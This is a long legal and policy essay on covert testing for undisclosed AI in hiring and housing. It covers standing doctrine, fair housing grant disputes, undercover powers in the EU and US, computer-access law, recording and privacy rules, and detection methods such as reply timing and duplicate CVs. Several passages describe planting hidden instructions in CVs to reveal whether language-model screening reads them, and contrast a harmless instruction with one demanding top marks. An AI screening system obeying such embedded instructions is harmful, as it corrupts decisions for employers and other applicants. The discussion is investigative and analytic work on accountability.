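In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as a concrete injury. A credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to outside businesses could sue over the false alerts, because no outside business had seen the alerts about the others.

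The company had also left a required summary of rights out of one mailing to consumers. The Court ruled that only Sergio Ramirez, who brought the case, could sue over the omission, because there was no evidence that anyone else in the group had opened the mailing or would have acted differently with the summary. The ruling left in place older cases in which the Court had let people sue after being refused information altogether, such as *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998). But it gave defendants a strong argument that a missing notice injures only someone who would have used it.

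The Court then took up a case that could have decided whether a tester can sue over missing information. Deborah Laufer, who has disabilities, had sued hundreds of hotels because their booking websites did not describe their accessibility, as federal rules require. She did not plan to stay at them. The First Circuit relied on *Havens* to let her sue a hotel in Maine, while other circuits had turned away similar plaintiffs. Laufer dropped her cases after a court disciplined one of her lawyers, and in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) the justices dismissed the dispute as moot, meaning nothing remained to decide. Justice Clarence Thomas would have held that she could not sue. He wrote separately that *Havens* was different because the housing statute gave Coleman a right to truthful information, whereas the disability statute gave Laufer only a right to be free from discrimination.

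### Organisations lose ground

Beginning in 2015, a fair housing group in Louisiana sent testers to an apartment complex to ask how a criminal record would affect an application. Agents told several of them that an automated computer system would reject anyone with a record and that staff had little discretion. The group sued, arguing that the policy excluded more Black applicants than white ones. The testers learned about the automation by asking, which an investigator looking for undisclosed AI should also try.

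In *LA Fair Housing Action v. Azalea Garden* (2023), Judge Wilson wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the fair housing group had no standing. He reasoned that testing was its routine activity, so the cost of testing could not be an injury. The group had also diverted effort from its annual conference and landlord training, but it had not alleged that it cancelled or postponed either. Judge James Ho agreed and proposed asking whether the organisation would be injured if it did nothing in response to the defendant's conduct. He quoted the ruling in *BMC Marketing* that harm from spending on tests is "self-inflicted".

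Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, pointing out that HOME's complaint in *Havens*, which described its injury in two general sentences, had been vaguer than this one. But the Supreme Court soon rejected the broader theory behind her position.

That ruling, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), concerned the abortion drug mifepristone rather than housing. Medical associations had challenged looser federal rules for the drug, and argued that they had standing because they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education in response. The Court held unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It called *Havens* "an unusual case" and explained that false information had damaged HOME's counselling service, much as a supplier's defective goods damage a shop.

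*The Standing Analysis in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued on the day of the decision that the Court had "all but overruled" *Havens* and would reverse any lower court that relied on it. The Sixth Circuit was more cautious. In January 2025 it sent back two cases that a Detroit fair housing group had brought against operators of homes for older people and had lost on the merits. Judge Moore (2025), in *Fair Hous. Ctr. of Metro. Detroit v. Am. House Grosse Pointe*, explained that the lower court had ruled before the mifepristone decision and should examine again, on a fuller record, whether the group had standing to sue.

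The new limit may not apply to individuals. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, in its *Order Denying Defendant Forest Hill Group LLC's Motion to Dismiss*, allowed a wheelchair user to sue over more than 40 alleged accessibility failures at an apartment complex he had visited. The judge found the mifepristone ruling irrelevant because it concerned organisations, and gave no weight to the plaintiff's other lawsuits. The order helps testers only somewhat, because the plaintiff was an advocate, not a hired tester, and alleged that the barriers had deterred him from renting there.

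### The CoreLogic ruling on screening software

The Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut, applied the new rule to a case about software. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, to move in with her. Her landlord ran his details through CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product from CoreLogic, which returned "Record(s) Found", and the landlord rejected him. Arroyo later learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge, which Pennsylvania authorities then withdrew.

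Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. The centre argued that screening by criminal record excluded disproportionate numbers of Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it had spent staff time investigating CrimSAFE, helping people it suspected the product had affected, and revising its training. A district judge accepted that use of staff time as an injury in 2020. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* that this was the same theory of injury the Supreme Court had rejected. The judges distinguished the centre from HOME, whose counselling was a core service that the landlord's lies had impaired. In their view, the centre did advocacy and informational work and had chosen to spend its resources on CoreLogic. The centre had tried to withdraw its claims five months after the oral argument,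 but the court refused.

Arroyo had standing but lost her housing discrimination claim as well. The landlord chose which offences and how many years of records CrimSAFE would search and decided whom to reject, so CoreLogic had not caused the denial of housing. This reasoning would make it hard to hold a software supplier responsible for how an operator uses its product, although the court did not exclude suppliers from the Fair Housing Act altogether.

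The ruling leaves some room for groups that investigate AI. Suppose an organisation helps disabled job seekers ask employers for an alternative to automated screening. If employers conceal the screening, the organisation's advisers cannot tell clients when to ask. The concealment then impairs a service that existed before any investigation, which resembles HOME's position. A group that exists mainly to test employers and publish the results would probably lack standing.

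### Public money for testing

Testing also depends on funding. Private groups did most of the work of enforcing the Fair Housing Act in the 1970s and 1980s, with little money. In 1987 Congress approved a $3 million pilot, the Fair Housing Initiatives Program, which it expanded and made permanent in 1992. According to the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), an average of 62 percent of the program's funding goes to investigation and enforcement, including testing.

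The complaint also quotes a 2011 HUD study, which found that testing evidence was "limited almost exclusively" to cases involving groups with these grants. By the alliance's own count, private groups handled 74 percent of the country's fair housing complaints in 2024, compared with about 5 percent for HUD. The complaint is one side's argument, but the HUD study supports the complaint's central point that there would be far less testing without the grants.

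In February 2025 HUD tried to cancel 78 grants in 33 states. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered it to restore them in late March (Meenan, 2025). The judge dissolved that order on April 14, after a Supreme Court ruling suggested that the case belonged in a different court (*Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. Dep't of Housing and Urban Development*, 2025). In November the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit sent the dispute back without deciding who was right.

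In a second case, two fair housing groups feared that HUD would let money for new grants lapse at the end of September 2025. On July 28, a court in Washington ordered the department to meet its legal obligations and draw up a detailed plan for awarding the money, according to the law firm Orrick's *District court grants partial TRO to housing orgs. in suit against HUD* (2025).

The largest dispute began on July 2, 2026, when HUD published new grant notices. It proposed to spend $46 million of the $56 million available for fiscal year 2025 on about five large awards, and to give the other $10 million to state and local agencies. None of that year's money would go to the enforcement grants that pay for most testing. A large award could not supply more than half of a recipient's yearly operating budget. The plaintiffs calculated that an applicant would need a budget of at least $5 million, while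 most fair housing groups have between $400,000 and $2 million.

HUD defended this as modernisation. It argued that the grant competition had become formulaic, and that it needed to address investigative backlogs, forms of discrimination that are harder to detect, and new technologies in the housing market. It also expected little disruption, because most existing recipients had multi-year awards.

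On August 26, Judge Joun found in *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) that HUD had probably acted arbitrarily and that its stated reasons were a pretext. Five awards could hardly broaden participation across the country, and some groups with multi-year awards, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, would receive nothing that year. The Massachusetts centre expected to lay off half its staff. Joun set aside the notices for fiscal year 2025 and told HUD to distribute the money under its 2024 structure (Real Estate News, *Fair housing groups notch win in legal battle with HUD*, 2026).

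The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) describes this as the third time a federal court had stopped an attack on the programme. The first of those victories lasted less than three weeks. The August order was also temporary and left a challenge to the fiscal year 2026 notices undecided.

The 1992 law allows grants for investigating "new or sophisticated forms of discrimination", which could include tenant-screening software that treats groups unequally. But the grants are for fighting housing discrimination, so it is unclear whether they would cover tests that show only that an operator failed to disclose its AI.

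### Could a tester sue over a missing AI notice?

An AI tester who is told nothing about AI is in a different position from Coleman, who was lied to. How much this difference matters depends on the disclosure law. The table compares section 804(d) with three disclosure laws, including California's bot law in the form that took effect in July 2019.

| Law | Whom it protects | What breaks it | Private lawsuits |
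|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act, section 804(d) | "any person" | Falsely stating, because of race or another protected trait, that a home is unavailable | Yes |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An employee, or a "candidate who has applied for a position", who lives in the city | Using a covered tool without giving notice | Preserves any existing right to sue, but does not expressly create one |
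| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | "an employee" | Using AI for covered purposes without giving notice | Yes, after a complaint to the state human rights department |
| California, bot law | "another person in California" | Using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to sell something or influence a vote | The law does not expressly create one |

The best textual argument for a tester comes from New York City's rules, which define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position by submitting what the employer requires. The rules do not require the candidate to want the job, just as section 804(d) does not require a bona fide offer. A tester who lives in the city and completes an application arguably has the same right to a notice as anyone else. An employer would reply that an application full of invented facts does not meet its requirements.

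If the argument succeeded, both members of a matched pair would have the same claim, because an employer that conceals its software leaves both applicants without a notice, even if one gets an interview. In a housing test, by contrast, only the tester who heard the lie can sue under section 804(d). The difference in the applicants' treatment helps prove that the software exists, but the injury would be the missing notice. Only real applicants can sue, however, so a correspondence test, which uses fictitious ones, would not produce a plaintiff.

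However, the notice has a practical purpose, because New York requires it to include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or an accommodation. A genuine applicant who never receives the notice loses the chance to make that request, but a tester would probably not have made it. After *TransUnion*, a federal court is likely to find that the tester suffered no injury. The Second Circuit ruled in *Harty v. West Point Realty* (2022) that a disabled man could not sue over missing accessibility details on a hotel's website when he had no plans to visit the area. In *Casillas v. Madison Avenue Associates* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled that a debtor could not sue over a notice that lacked a required instruction, because she had never meant to use the right that the instruction described.

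State courts are not bound by Article III, so a tester might do better there. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her son's thumbprint without the notice and consent state law required. She did not have to show any further harm. But Illinois's AI law requires notice to "an employee", and the state's general definition of that word covers paid workers, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but doesn't mention other applicants. A tester could answer that the same law regulates recruitment and hiring, so it makes little sense to notify only people who already have jobs. The state's final rules may settle the point.

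California's law has the wording closest to *Havens* because it protects any "person" in the state from being misled. A customer who asks whether an online agent is human and gets a false answer has been lied to, as Coleman was. But a tester would have to prove that the operator intended to deceive, and would need another law to sue under. The obvious candidate, California's unfair competition law, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, so a tester who bought nothing could not sue under it.

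As these laws are now worded, a tester is more useful as a witness than as a plaintiff, because a witness does not need standing. The Fifth Circuit noted in *Azalea Garden* that a group without standing may still help injured people sue. A genuine applicant who would have asked for an alternative has a much better claim to a concrete injury, and the tester's evidence could help show that the employer was using the software.

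## What regulators and researchers may do when they test

A tester who only appears as a witness does not need standing to sue, but must still gather evidence lawfully. Posing as a job applicant can involve using a false name, opening an account that a website's terms forbid, recording secretly, and collecting personal data about the recruiter who replies. Some public authorities have express powers to conceal their identity. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have no such powers, so they can test only in ways that no law prohibits.

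### Undercover powers in the European Union

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products sold in the EU meet its rules. Regulation 2019/1020, as amended by the European Union (2024), requires member states to let these authorities acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and inspect and reverse-engineer them. The authorities may open an investigation without a complaint. A member state can require them to apply to a court first, and any use of these powers must be proportionate to the harm.

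The AI Act extends this regime to AI. Under its market surveillance article (*Article 74*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), every AI system within the Act's scope counts as a product. The authorities' powers also extend to every business the Act covers, so they apply to an employer that uses hiring software as well as to the company that built it. The article applies from August 2, 2026.

The power to acquire samples works better against developers than against employers, however. An inspector can buy a hiring tool under a false name and take it apart, but an inspector who sends an employer a CV acquires no sample and sees only the decision. An authority might argue that sending the CV counts as inspecting the system from a distance, because Article 74 lets it use the cover-identity power "remotely, as appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI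 Systems in the Union Market*, think this probably means that the inspector need not be in the same country as the business, but the Act doesn't explain the word. They also found that no national court had yet referred a question about Regulation 2019/1020 to the EU's Court of Justice. The listed powers are a minimum, so a member state could settle the matter by expressly allowing inspectors to pose as applicants.

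Consumer protection authorities have a power better suited to services. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) lets them make test purchases of goods or services under a cover identity and observe, study or test what they buy. EU Monitor calls this "mystery shopping" and gives checks for geographical discrimination as an example. But the regulation deals with cross-border infringements and protects consumers, not job applicants. It also applies only to the laws listed in its annex, and as of September 2025 no amendment had added the AI Act.

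The annex does include the Consumer Rights Directive, which since 2022 has required online traders to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. An authority that suspects a shop of hiding this could send in buyers with different profiles. It may also instruct a "designated body", such as a consumer organisation, to gather the evidence, if national law allows this and the other authorities concerned agree. Many authorities may need the help. In a 2024 review available on EU Monitor, the European Commission listed weak national capacity to detect new infringements among the regulation's problems.

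### Federal testers in the United States

The US Justice Department has run its own housing tests since 1992. According to the department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*, it hires private fair housing groups and trains non-lawyer employees from around the country who volunteer as testers. By February 2025, the tests had helped it resolve 111 cases and recover more than $15.3 million. The department may sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, so it does not need an injured tester. It also tests under laws on lending, disability and public accommodations such as hotels, but neither these laws nor the housing law requires anyone to disclose that they use AI.

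The department last updated those figures before most of the recent changes to its Civil Rights Division, so it is unclear how much testing it still does. Harmeet Dhillon took over the division in April 2025 and gave its housing section a policy statement that did not mention the Fair Housing Act, according to the *Supplemental Memo on Shifting Enforcement Priorities and Staffing Changes* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025). Welch is a Democrat and a critic of the changes, but his memo prints the statement in full and takes its staffing figures from the department. More than 368 people had left the division by July 2025. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, puts the loss at about 75 percent of the division's attorneys by the spring of 2026, so even if testing continues, far fewer lawyers are left to bring cases based on the results.

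The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first used mystery shoppers to support a discrimination case in 2016. It had sent Black and white testers to branches of BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank, to ask about mortgages. The bank agreed to pay about $10.6 million to settle claims by the bureau and the Justice Department. In November 2024 the bureau published matched-pair tests of small business lending in two counties. Five months later, an internal memo on priorities limited its racial discrimination work to cases with proven intent and "actual identified victims". Testers who never wanted a loan are unlikely to count as victims, so their evidence would now have to support a real borrower's case.

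Federal testing of employers never developed to the same extent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, paid two private groups to run a pilot in 1997 but dropped the idea after Republican leaders in Congress objected. Walk reports that the commission's staffing has since fallen to its lowest level in more than 40 years.

In its *Letter to DOJ re* (2024), Upturn, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the Justice Department to set up a working group with the other civil rights agencies. The group would build the government's own ability to test for algorithmic discrimination and help with enforcement cases. Nine other organisations signed the letter, which relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order required the department to coordinate the agencies' work on the subject.

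President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, less than a year after the letter, and federal policy then moved away from the kind of case the working group would have brought. When an algorithm unintentionally disadvantages a group, lawyers usually challenge it under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which is based on effects. According to LeadingAge's *Trump Administration Axes Disparate Impact Civil Rights Protections*, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money on December 9, 2025. The doctrine still applies to private employers under Title VII. Upturn's proposal concerned discrimination, but the same testers and technical staff could have looked for undisclosed AI.

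### Terms of service and computer access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, group regulators, journalists and non-profits together as third-party auditors because the organisation under audit has not hired them. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because auditors can then attribute the results definitively to the AI system. This argument assumes that the auditor knows there is an AI system to query. Private investigators looking for a hidden one have only the access any member of the public has, and they usually have to accept a website's terms of service to get it.

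Job sites commonly forbid false accounts, and for years researchers feared that creating one was a federal crime as well as a breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". If a site's terms decide who is authorised, a researcher who signs up as an invented job seeker has no authorisation to use the site.

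Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test whether hiring sites discriminated by race or sex. In 2016, they and others sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act violated their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because this made the researchers' plans lawful under the Act, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. His ruling does not bind other courts.

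In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which binds lower courts, the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that an improper purpose is not enough. This helps testers, but the Court left open whether a written policy can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, but it can withdraw that policy at any time.

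These rulings concern access, but another part of the Act punishes people who send information to a computer and intentionally cause "damage", which includes impairing the integrity of data. An employer might argue that a CV with a planted instruction does this if it corrupts a screening system's scores. The argument seems weak if the instruction only makes the software use an unusual word, and stronger if it tells the software to give the applicant top marks, so a cautious tester would use only the first kind of instruction.

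Testers may still be sued for breach of contract. In 2022, a federal judge in California ruled that hiQ Labs, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors used false profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. In 2024, another judge in the same district dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over data it had collected from the platform. X wanted compensation for advertisers who left after reading the group's reports, but the judge ruled that it could not recover those losses as damages for breach of contract. X appealed. More often, testers lose their accounts, as New York University researchers did in 2021 while studying political advertising on Facebook.

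Courts have also been fairly lenient about reporters' lies. In the 1990s two ABC reporters used false CVs to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded the chain more than $5.5 million. In 1999 an appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and left $2 in damages for trespass and for breaching an employee's duty of loyalty, which a tester who never accepts a job doesn't owe.

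Other limits apply regardless of the site's terms. Using a false Social Security number is a federal crime, so a tester has to withdraw before any background check that requires a number.

### Recordings, personal data and ethics review

Newsday could use hidden cameras on Long Island because New York law, like federal law, generally allows a secret recording if one participant consents, and the tester is a participant. California and Illinois generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. A call between states may have to follow the stricter state's rule, as the California Supreme Court held in 2006 when a brokerage in Georgia recorded calls with California clients. A tester who phones a customer service line does not know whether a person will answer, so they must follow the rules for recording people. Emails and chat transcripts raise fewer legal problems because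 the tester is only keeping messages addressed to them.

Replies often contain a recruiter's name, which is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The investigator needs a lawful reason to hold it and would normally have to tell the recruiter. The regulation waives that notice where it would defeat the purpose of research, but only for data obtained from someone other than the person concerned. The waiver therefore doesn't cover a covert email exchange with the recruiter. Member states must also exempt journalism and academic expression where this is needed to protect free speech, but the exemptions vary by country. The simplest approach is to record the employer's decision and delete the recruiter's name.

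In the United States, universities send research on people to an ethics board. Under the federal rules, the board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. It can also require the researchers to explain the study to the subjects afterwards. Journalists and campaign groups usually have no such board.

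A board may also decide that a study of organisations isn't research on people. This happened at Princeton University in 2021, when researchers studying compliance with privacy laws emailed website operators under invented names. They asked how each site handled requests for personal data and cited a legal deadline for replying. Some recipients who ran small personal sites took the email for a legal threat and paid for advice. The researchers apologised, stopped the study and promised to delete the data.

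### Objections to covert testing

The usual defense of deception in these tests is that concealed conduct is hard to expose any other way. Judges accepted this defense in housing cases, but they were weighing a lie against racial discrimination. Failing to post a notice about software is a lesser wrong, so the same lie is harder to justify. An investigator should first look for published notices and ask the employer openly whether it uses AI. If the employer denies it, a covert test is easier to justify because there is a specific statement to check.

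Fictitious applications also take up staff time. In a 2022 study of hiring discrimination, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported sending about 83,000 of them to 108 large US companies, or roughly 770 each. If recruiters spent two minutes on each application, each company would have lost about 26 hours. That is little time for a large company but a lot for a shop with one manager. Tests for hidden AI also take the most time from the employers they should clear, because staff there read every application, while software can reject a CV without anyone reading it.

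The most serious objection is that testing can harm real applicants. Suppose an employer interviews the best 10 of 200 candidates and two of the 10 are fictitious. Two real people lose an interview unless the testers withdraw the fictitious candidates early enough for the employer to invite real ones instead. Testing could also do longer-lasting harm, because a recruiter whose invitations to certain applicants keep going unanswered may become less willing to invite similar people.

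Testers can reduce these harms by choosing large employers that recruit for the same job all year, limiting the number of applications, declining invitations within a day and stopping as soon as the result is clear. With these precautions, the case for testing is reasonably strong for a national retailer but much weaker for a small firm with a single vacancy, where a real applicant could lose the only job on offer.

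### The same test by three investigators

Suppose a retailer in New York City hires cashiers all year and has posted no notice about AI. An investigator plans to send it 20 matched pairs of CVs over two months through a job site that bans false accounts. One CV in each pair contains a harmless planted instruction. If the retailer phones an applicant, the investigator will record the call. This is lawful for all three investigators if both people on the call are in New York.

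| Step | City agency | University team | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before starting | Its own legal authority to investigate | Ethics board | None required |
| Applying under false names | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Breaking the job site's terms | The computer-access law exempts authorised law enforcement | Breach of contract; prosecution unlikely | Breach of contract; prosecution unlikely |
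| Demanding the retailer's records | Yes | No | Not without a lawsuit |
| Naming the retailer | In a formal charge | Often avoided | Yes, at the risk of a libel suit |

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would be the obvious agency to run the test, but accounts differ on whether Local Law 144 lets it investigate without a complaint. It is also arguable whether a consumer agency counts as "law enforcement" under the computer-access law. The city has experience with testing. *Trump's Slumlord Administration Is Gutting the Fair Housing Act* (Mystal, 2025) recounts that the Justice Department's 1973 housing discrimination suit against Donald Trump and his father used evidence from testers who worked for the city's human rights agency. In 2015 the City Council ordered the agency's successor to spend a year testing employers with matched pairs.

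The university team would have to persuade its ethics board that the retailer's recruiters face little risk. The board may approve the study on condition that the team reports only overall results. The team could then publish how many employers reacted to the instruction, but could not tell the department which ones.

The campaign group can start soonest and has the most freedom to name the retailer, but a mistake could do it serious harm. It could avoid false identities by recruiting real job seekers who live in the city and agree to add the instruction to their own, truthful CVs. Any who wanted the job would have a better claim to standing than a tester. The job seekers would risk annoying an employer they might want to work for, so the group would have to explain that risk before they agreed. The group could then send the paired CVs and the replies to the department with a complaint, and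 ask it to demand the retailer's records.

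## Testing whether software screens applicants

Job applicants see very little of how an employer chooses beyond an acknowledgement of their CV, followed by an invitation, a rejection or silence. An investigator can record when each reply arrives and what it contains, and compare the replies sent to matched pairs of applicants. Several patterns in the replies suggest that software is screening applicants, although each can have another cause.

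The choice of vacancy affects what a test can find. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, based on the UK data protection regulator's talks with employers, found that they automated recruitment only for some roles, mainly those that attract many applicants and those for graduates or people early in their careers. Employers usually used the tools early in the process, before a candidate had dealt with anyone in person. A test that uses a finance director vacancy could therefore find nothing at a company that uses AI to screen all its applicants for cashier jobs.

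### The speed and hour of the reply

A very quick rejection at an odd hour is the simplest sign of automation, because a recruiter normally works office hours and has other applications to read first. A US judge has accepted this inference, at least provisionally.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems. He says they all rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts his allegation that he applied for one of the jobs, in customer service at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later. Lin wrote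 that his middle-of-the-night rejections gave rise to "a plausible inference that the decision was automated".

Workday had asked Lin to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true and decide only whether they made it plausible that software had rejected him. She did not find that it had. She also inferred that the algorithms were rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, but for that she relied on the number of rejections and his allegations about biased training data as well as the timing.

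*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, suggests that the rejection after 55 minutes may simply have come from software applying an employer's "knockout" criteria, such as a minimum qualification. The rejection would still be automatic, but some disclosure laws, including New York City's Local Law 144, don't count a rule entered by a manager as AI.

Software may also deliver a decision that a person made. Washington State University's *New automatic candidate messages now in place for Job Application process* describes how Workday emails some candidates automatically after staff decline an application and select a reason. If an employer sent such messages in an overnight batch, decisions a recruiter made in the afternoon would seem to have been made at 2 a.m. Lin made a similar distinction in her order, where she said that an email provider does not take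 part in a hiring decision merely because the rejection is sent through its program. A rejection sent at 1:50 a.m. New York time could also come from a recruiter in India, where it is around midday.

Most of these explanations account better for the time of day a rejection was sent than for how quickly it came. An overnight batch cannot explain the rejection of an application that arrived 55 minutes earlier, unless someone read it in that time. The investigator should therefore send applications at different hours and measure how long each reply takes. If replies always take about 40 minutes, even at three in the morning on a public holiday, their timing does not depend on anyone's working day. If replies to overnight applications all arrive after nine in the morning, a person may be reading the applications, or the software may be holding its replies until then. An employer can easily add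 a delay, so a slow reply is not evidence that a person read the application.

The investigator can also check for a knockout rule by submitting one CV that fails a requirement stated in the advertisement and another that meets every requirement but is otherwise weak. If only the first is rejected within minutes, a knockout rule is the likely cause. If both are rejected that quickly, the software is probably using more than the advertised requirements, although the employer may have knockout criteria that it did not advertise.

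No court has yet decided what rejected Mobley. On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants may bring age claims based on a tool's effects, as HR Dive (2026) reported, but dismissed some other claims and gave the plaintiffs three weeks to amend them. On June 22 she allowed the amended claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that Workday's software picks up signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On November 10 the company asked Lin to refuse a class action and to break up a group of more than 15,000 older applicants who had joined the age claim. Its lawyers argue that for the overwhelming majority of these applicants, there is no evidence that the AI features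 scored them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has made no finding on this. If Workday is right, an applicant cannot tell from a rejection alone whether AI was involved.

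Workday's name in the address of an application page is also weak evidence that software screens applicants. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software, and each can switch its skills-matching tool on or off. The tool compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and gives the employer a grade for the match, from "strong" to "low", according to Workday's account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

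The lawsuit may also eventually help investigators collect reference samples, which are otherwise hard to find. Workday's count implies that someone has sorted about 600 employers by whether they had switched on these features. If that list became public, an investigator could collect the samples by sending the same matched pairs to employers in both groups. Employers that had not switched on the features might still use another company's AI, so the investigator would have to check for that.

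### Consistency across duplicates

Software that applies a fixed rule treats identical CVs identically, but systems built on language models often don't, because they can give different answers to the same input. Recruiters can also judge identical CVs differently, because they may be tired or may have just read about a better applicant.

Privacy International, a campaign group in London, showed how large the variation can be. In January and February 2026, its staff signed up as an employer for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), they posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using the text of the group's past advertisements. Two staff members each wrote a short CV based on their real career. Each sent the same CV to all ten listings for their role, under numbered identities, and later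 sent all ten copies to a single listing.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria scored copies of the same legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and copies of the technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores on Talenteria also varied when all the copies went to one listing. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten copies of the technologist's CV a match of 28 percent, but the other two got different scores.

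The staff then told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten legal officer applications did, but the platform left both uncategorised, together with one that had scored 7. If it had followed the instruction, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of these applications, or 36 percent, would have contained one success and one rejection, even though the person, the CV and the job were the same. The platform also rejected only two of the ten technologist applications, though all ten scored below 6. Both rejected applications had scored 2.83, as had others that it did not reject.

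Privacy International's experiment shows that an investigator should not take inconsistent answers as a sign of human screening. It does not show that an outsider can detect AI, because Privacy International already knew that both platforms used AI and, as the employer, could see every score. Talenteria (2026) fairly replied that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently, which means that both kinds of screening can produce the same mixed results.

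Consistent answers are hard to interpret too. The technologist's scores varied by 1.4 points, but all were far below the cut-off of 6, so a platform that applied it properly would have rejected every copy. The noisy model would have looked consistent from outside. An employer that always gives the same answer may be using a fixed rule or a careful recruiter, or the CV may be far from the cut-off.

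Duplicates are therefore useful mainly as a baseline. If 36 percent of duplicate pairs get different answers, the investigator cannot attribute a similar rate among matched pairs to the chosen feature. The investigator should also send both members of a pair close together. If one version of a CV went out in May and the other in June, the investigator might mistake a software update for the effect of the wording. Talenteria, for example, releases a new version about once a month, and after Privacy International's test it moved from the GPT-4 generation of OpenAI's models to the GPT-5 family. Some of its customers choose their own model.

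### A sharp cut-off on one field

The clearest success for a paired test of hiring software came from one applicant who applied twice. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she reapplied with the same information but a more recent date of birth and got an interview, according to HR Dive.

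She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which sued the company in May 2022 after settlement talks failed. The EEOC (2022) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. The company denied the allegations and argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect. It settled in August 2023 for $365,000. In September 2023, a court order also barred the company from asking applicants' dates of birth before offering them a job. By then the company had stopped hiring in the United States.

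The rule in the EEOC's complaint against iTutorGroup doesn't require AI, since a programmer could write it in one line that compares a date of birth with two numbers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* nevertheless describes the case as one about AI-aided software, and commentators often call it the first AI discrimination settlement. The woman's two applications and the immediate rejection were good evidence of age discrimination and automation, respectively, but neither showed that the software had learned anything from data.

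Even the evidence of automation came mostly from the speed. A prejudiced recruiter could also have rejected her at 55 and invited her when she claimed to be younger. With only one pair of applications, the second might also have succeeded because it reached a different recruiter or new positions had opened.

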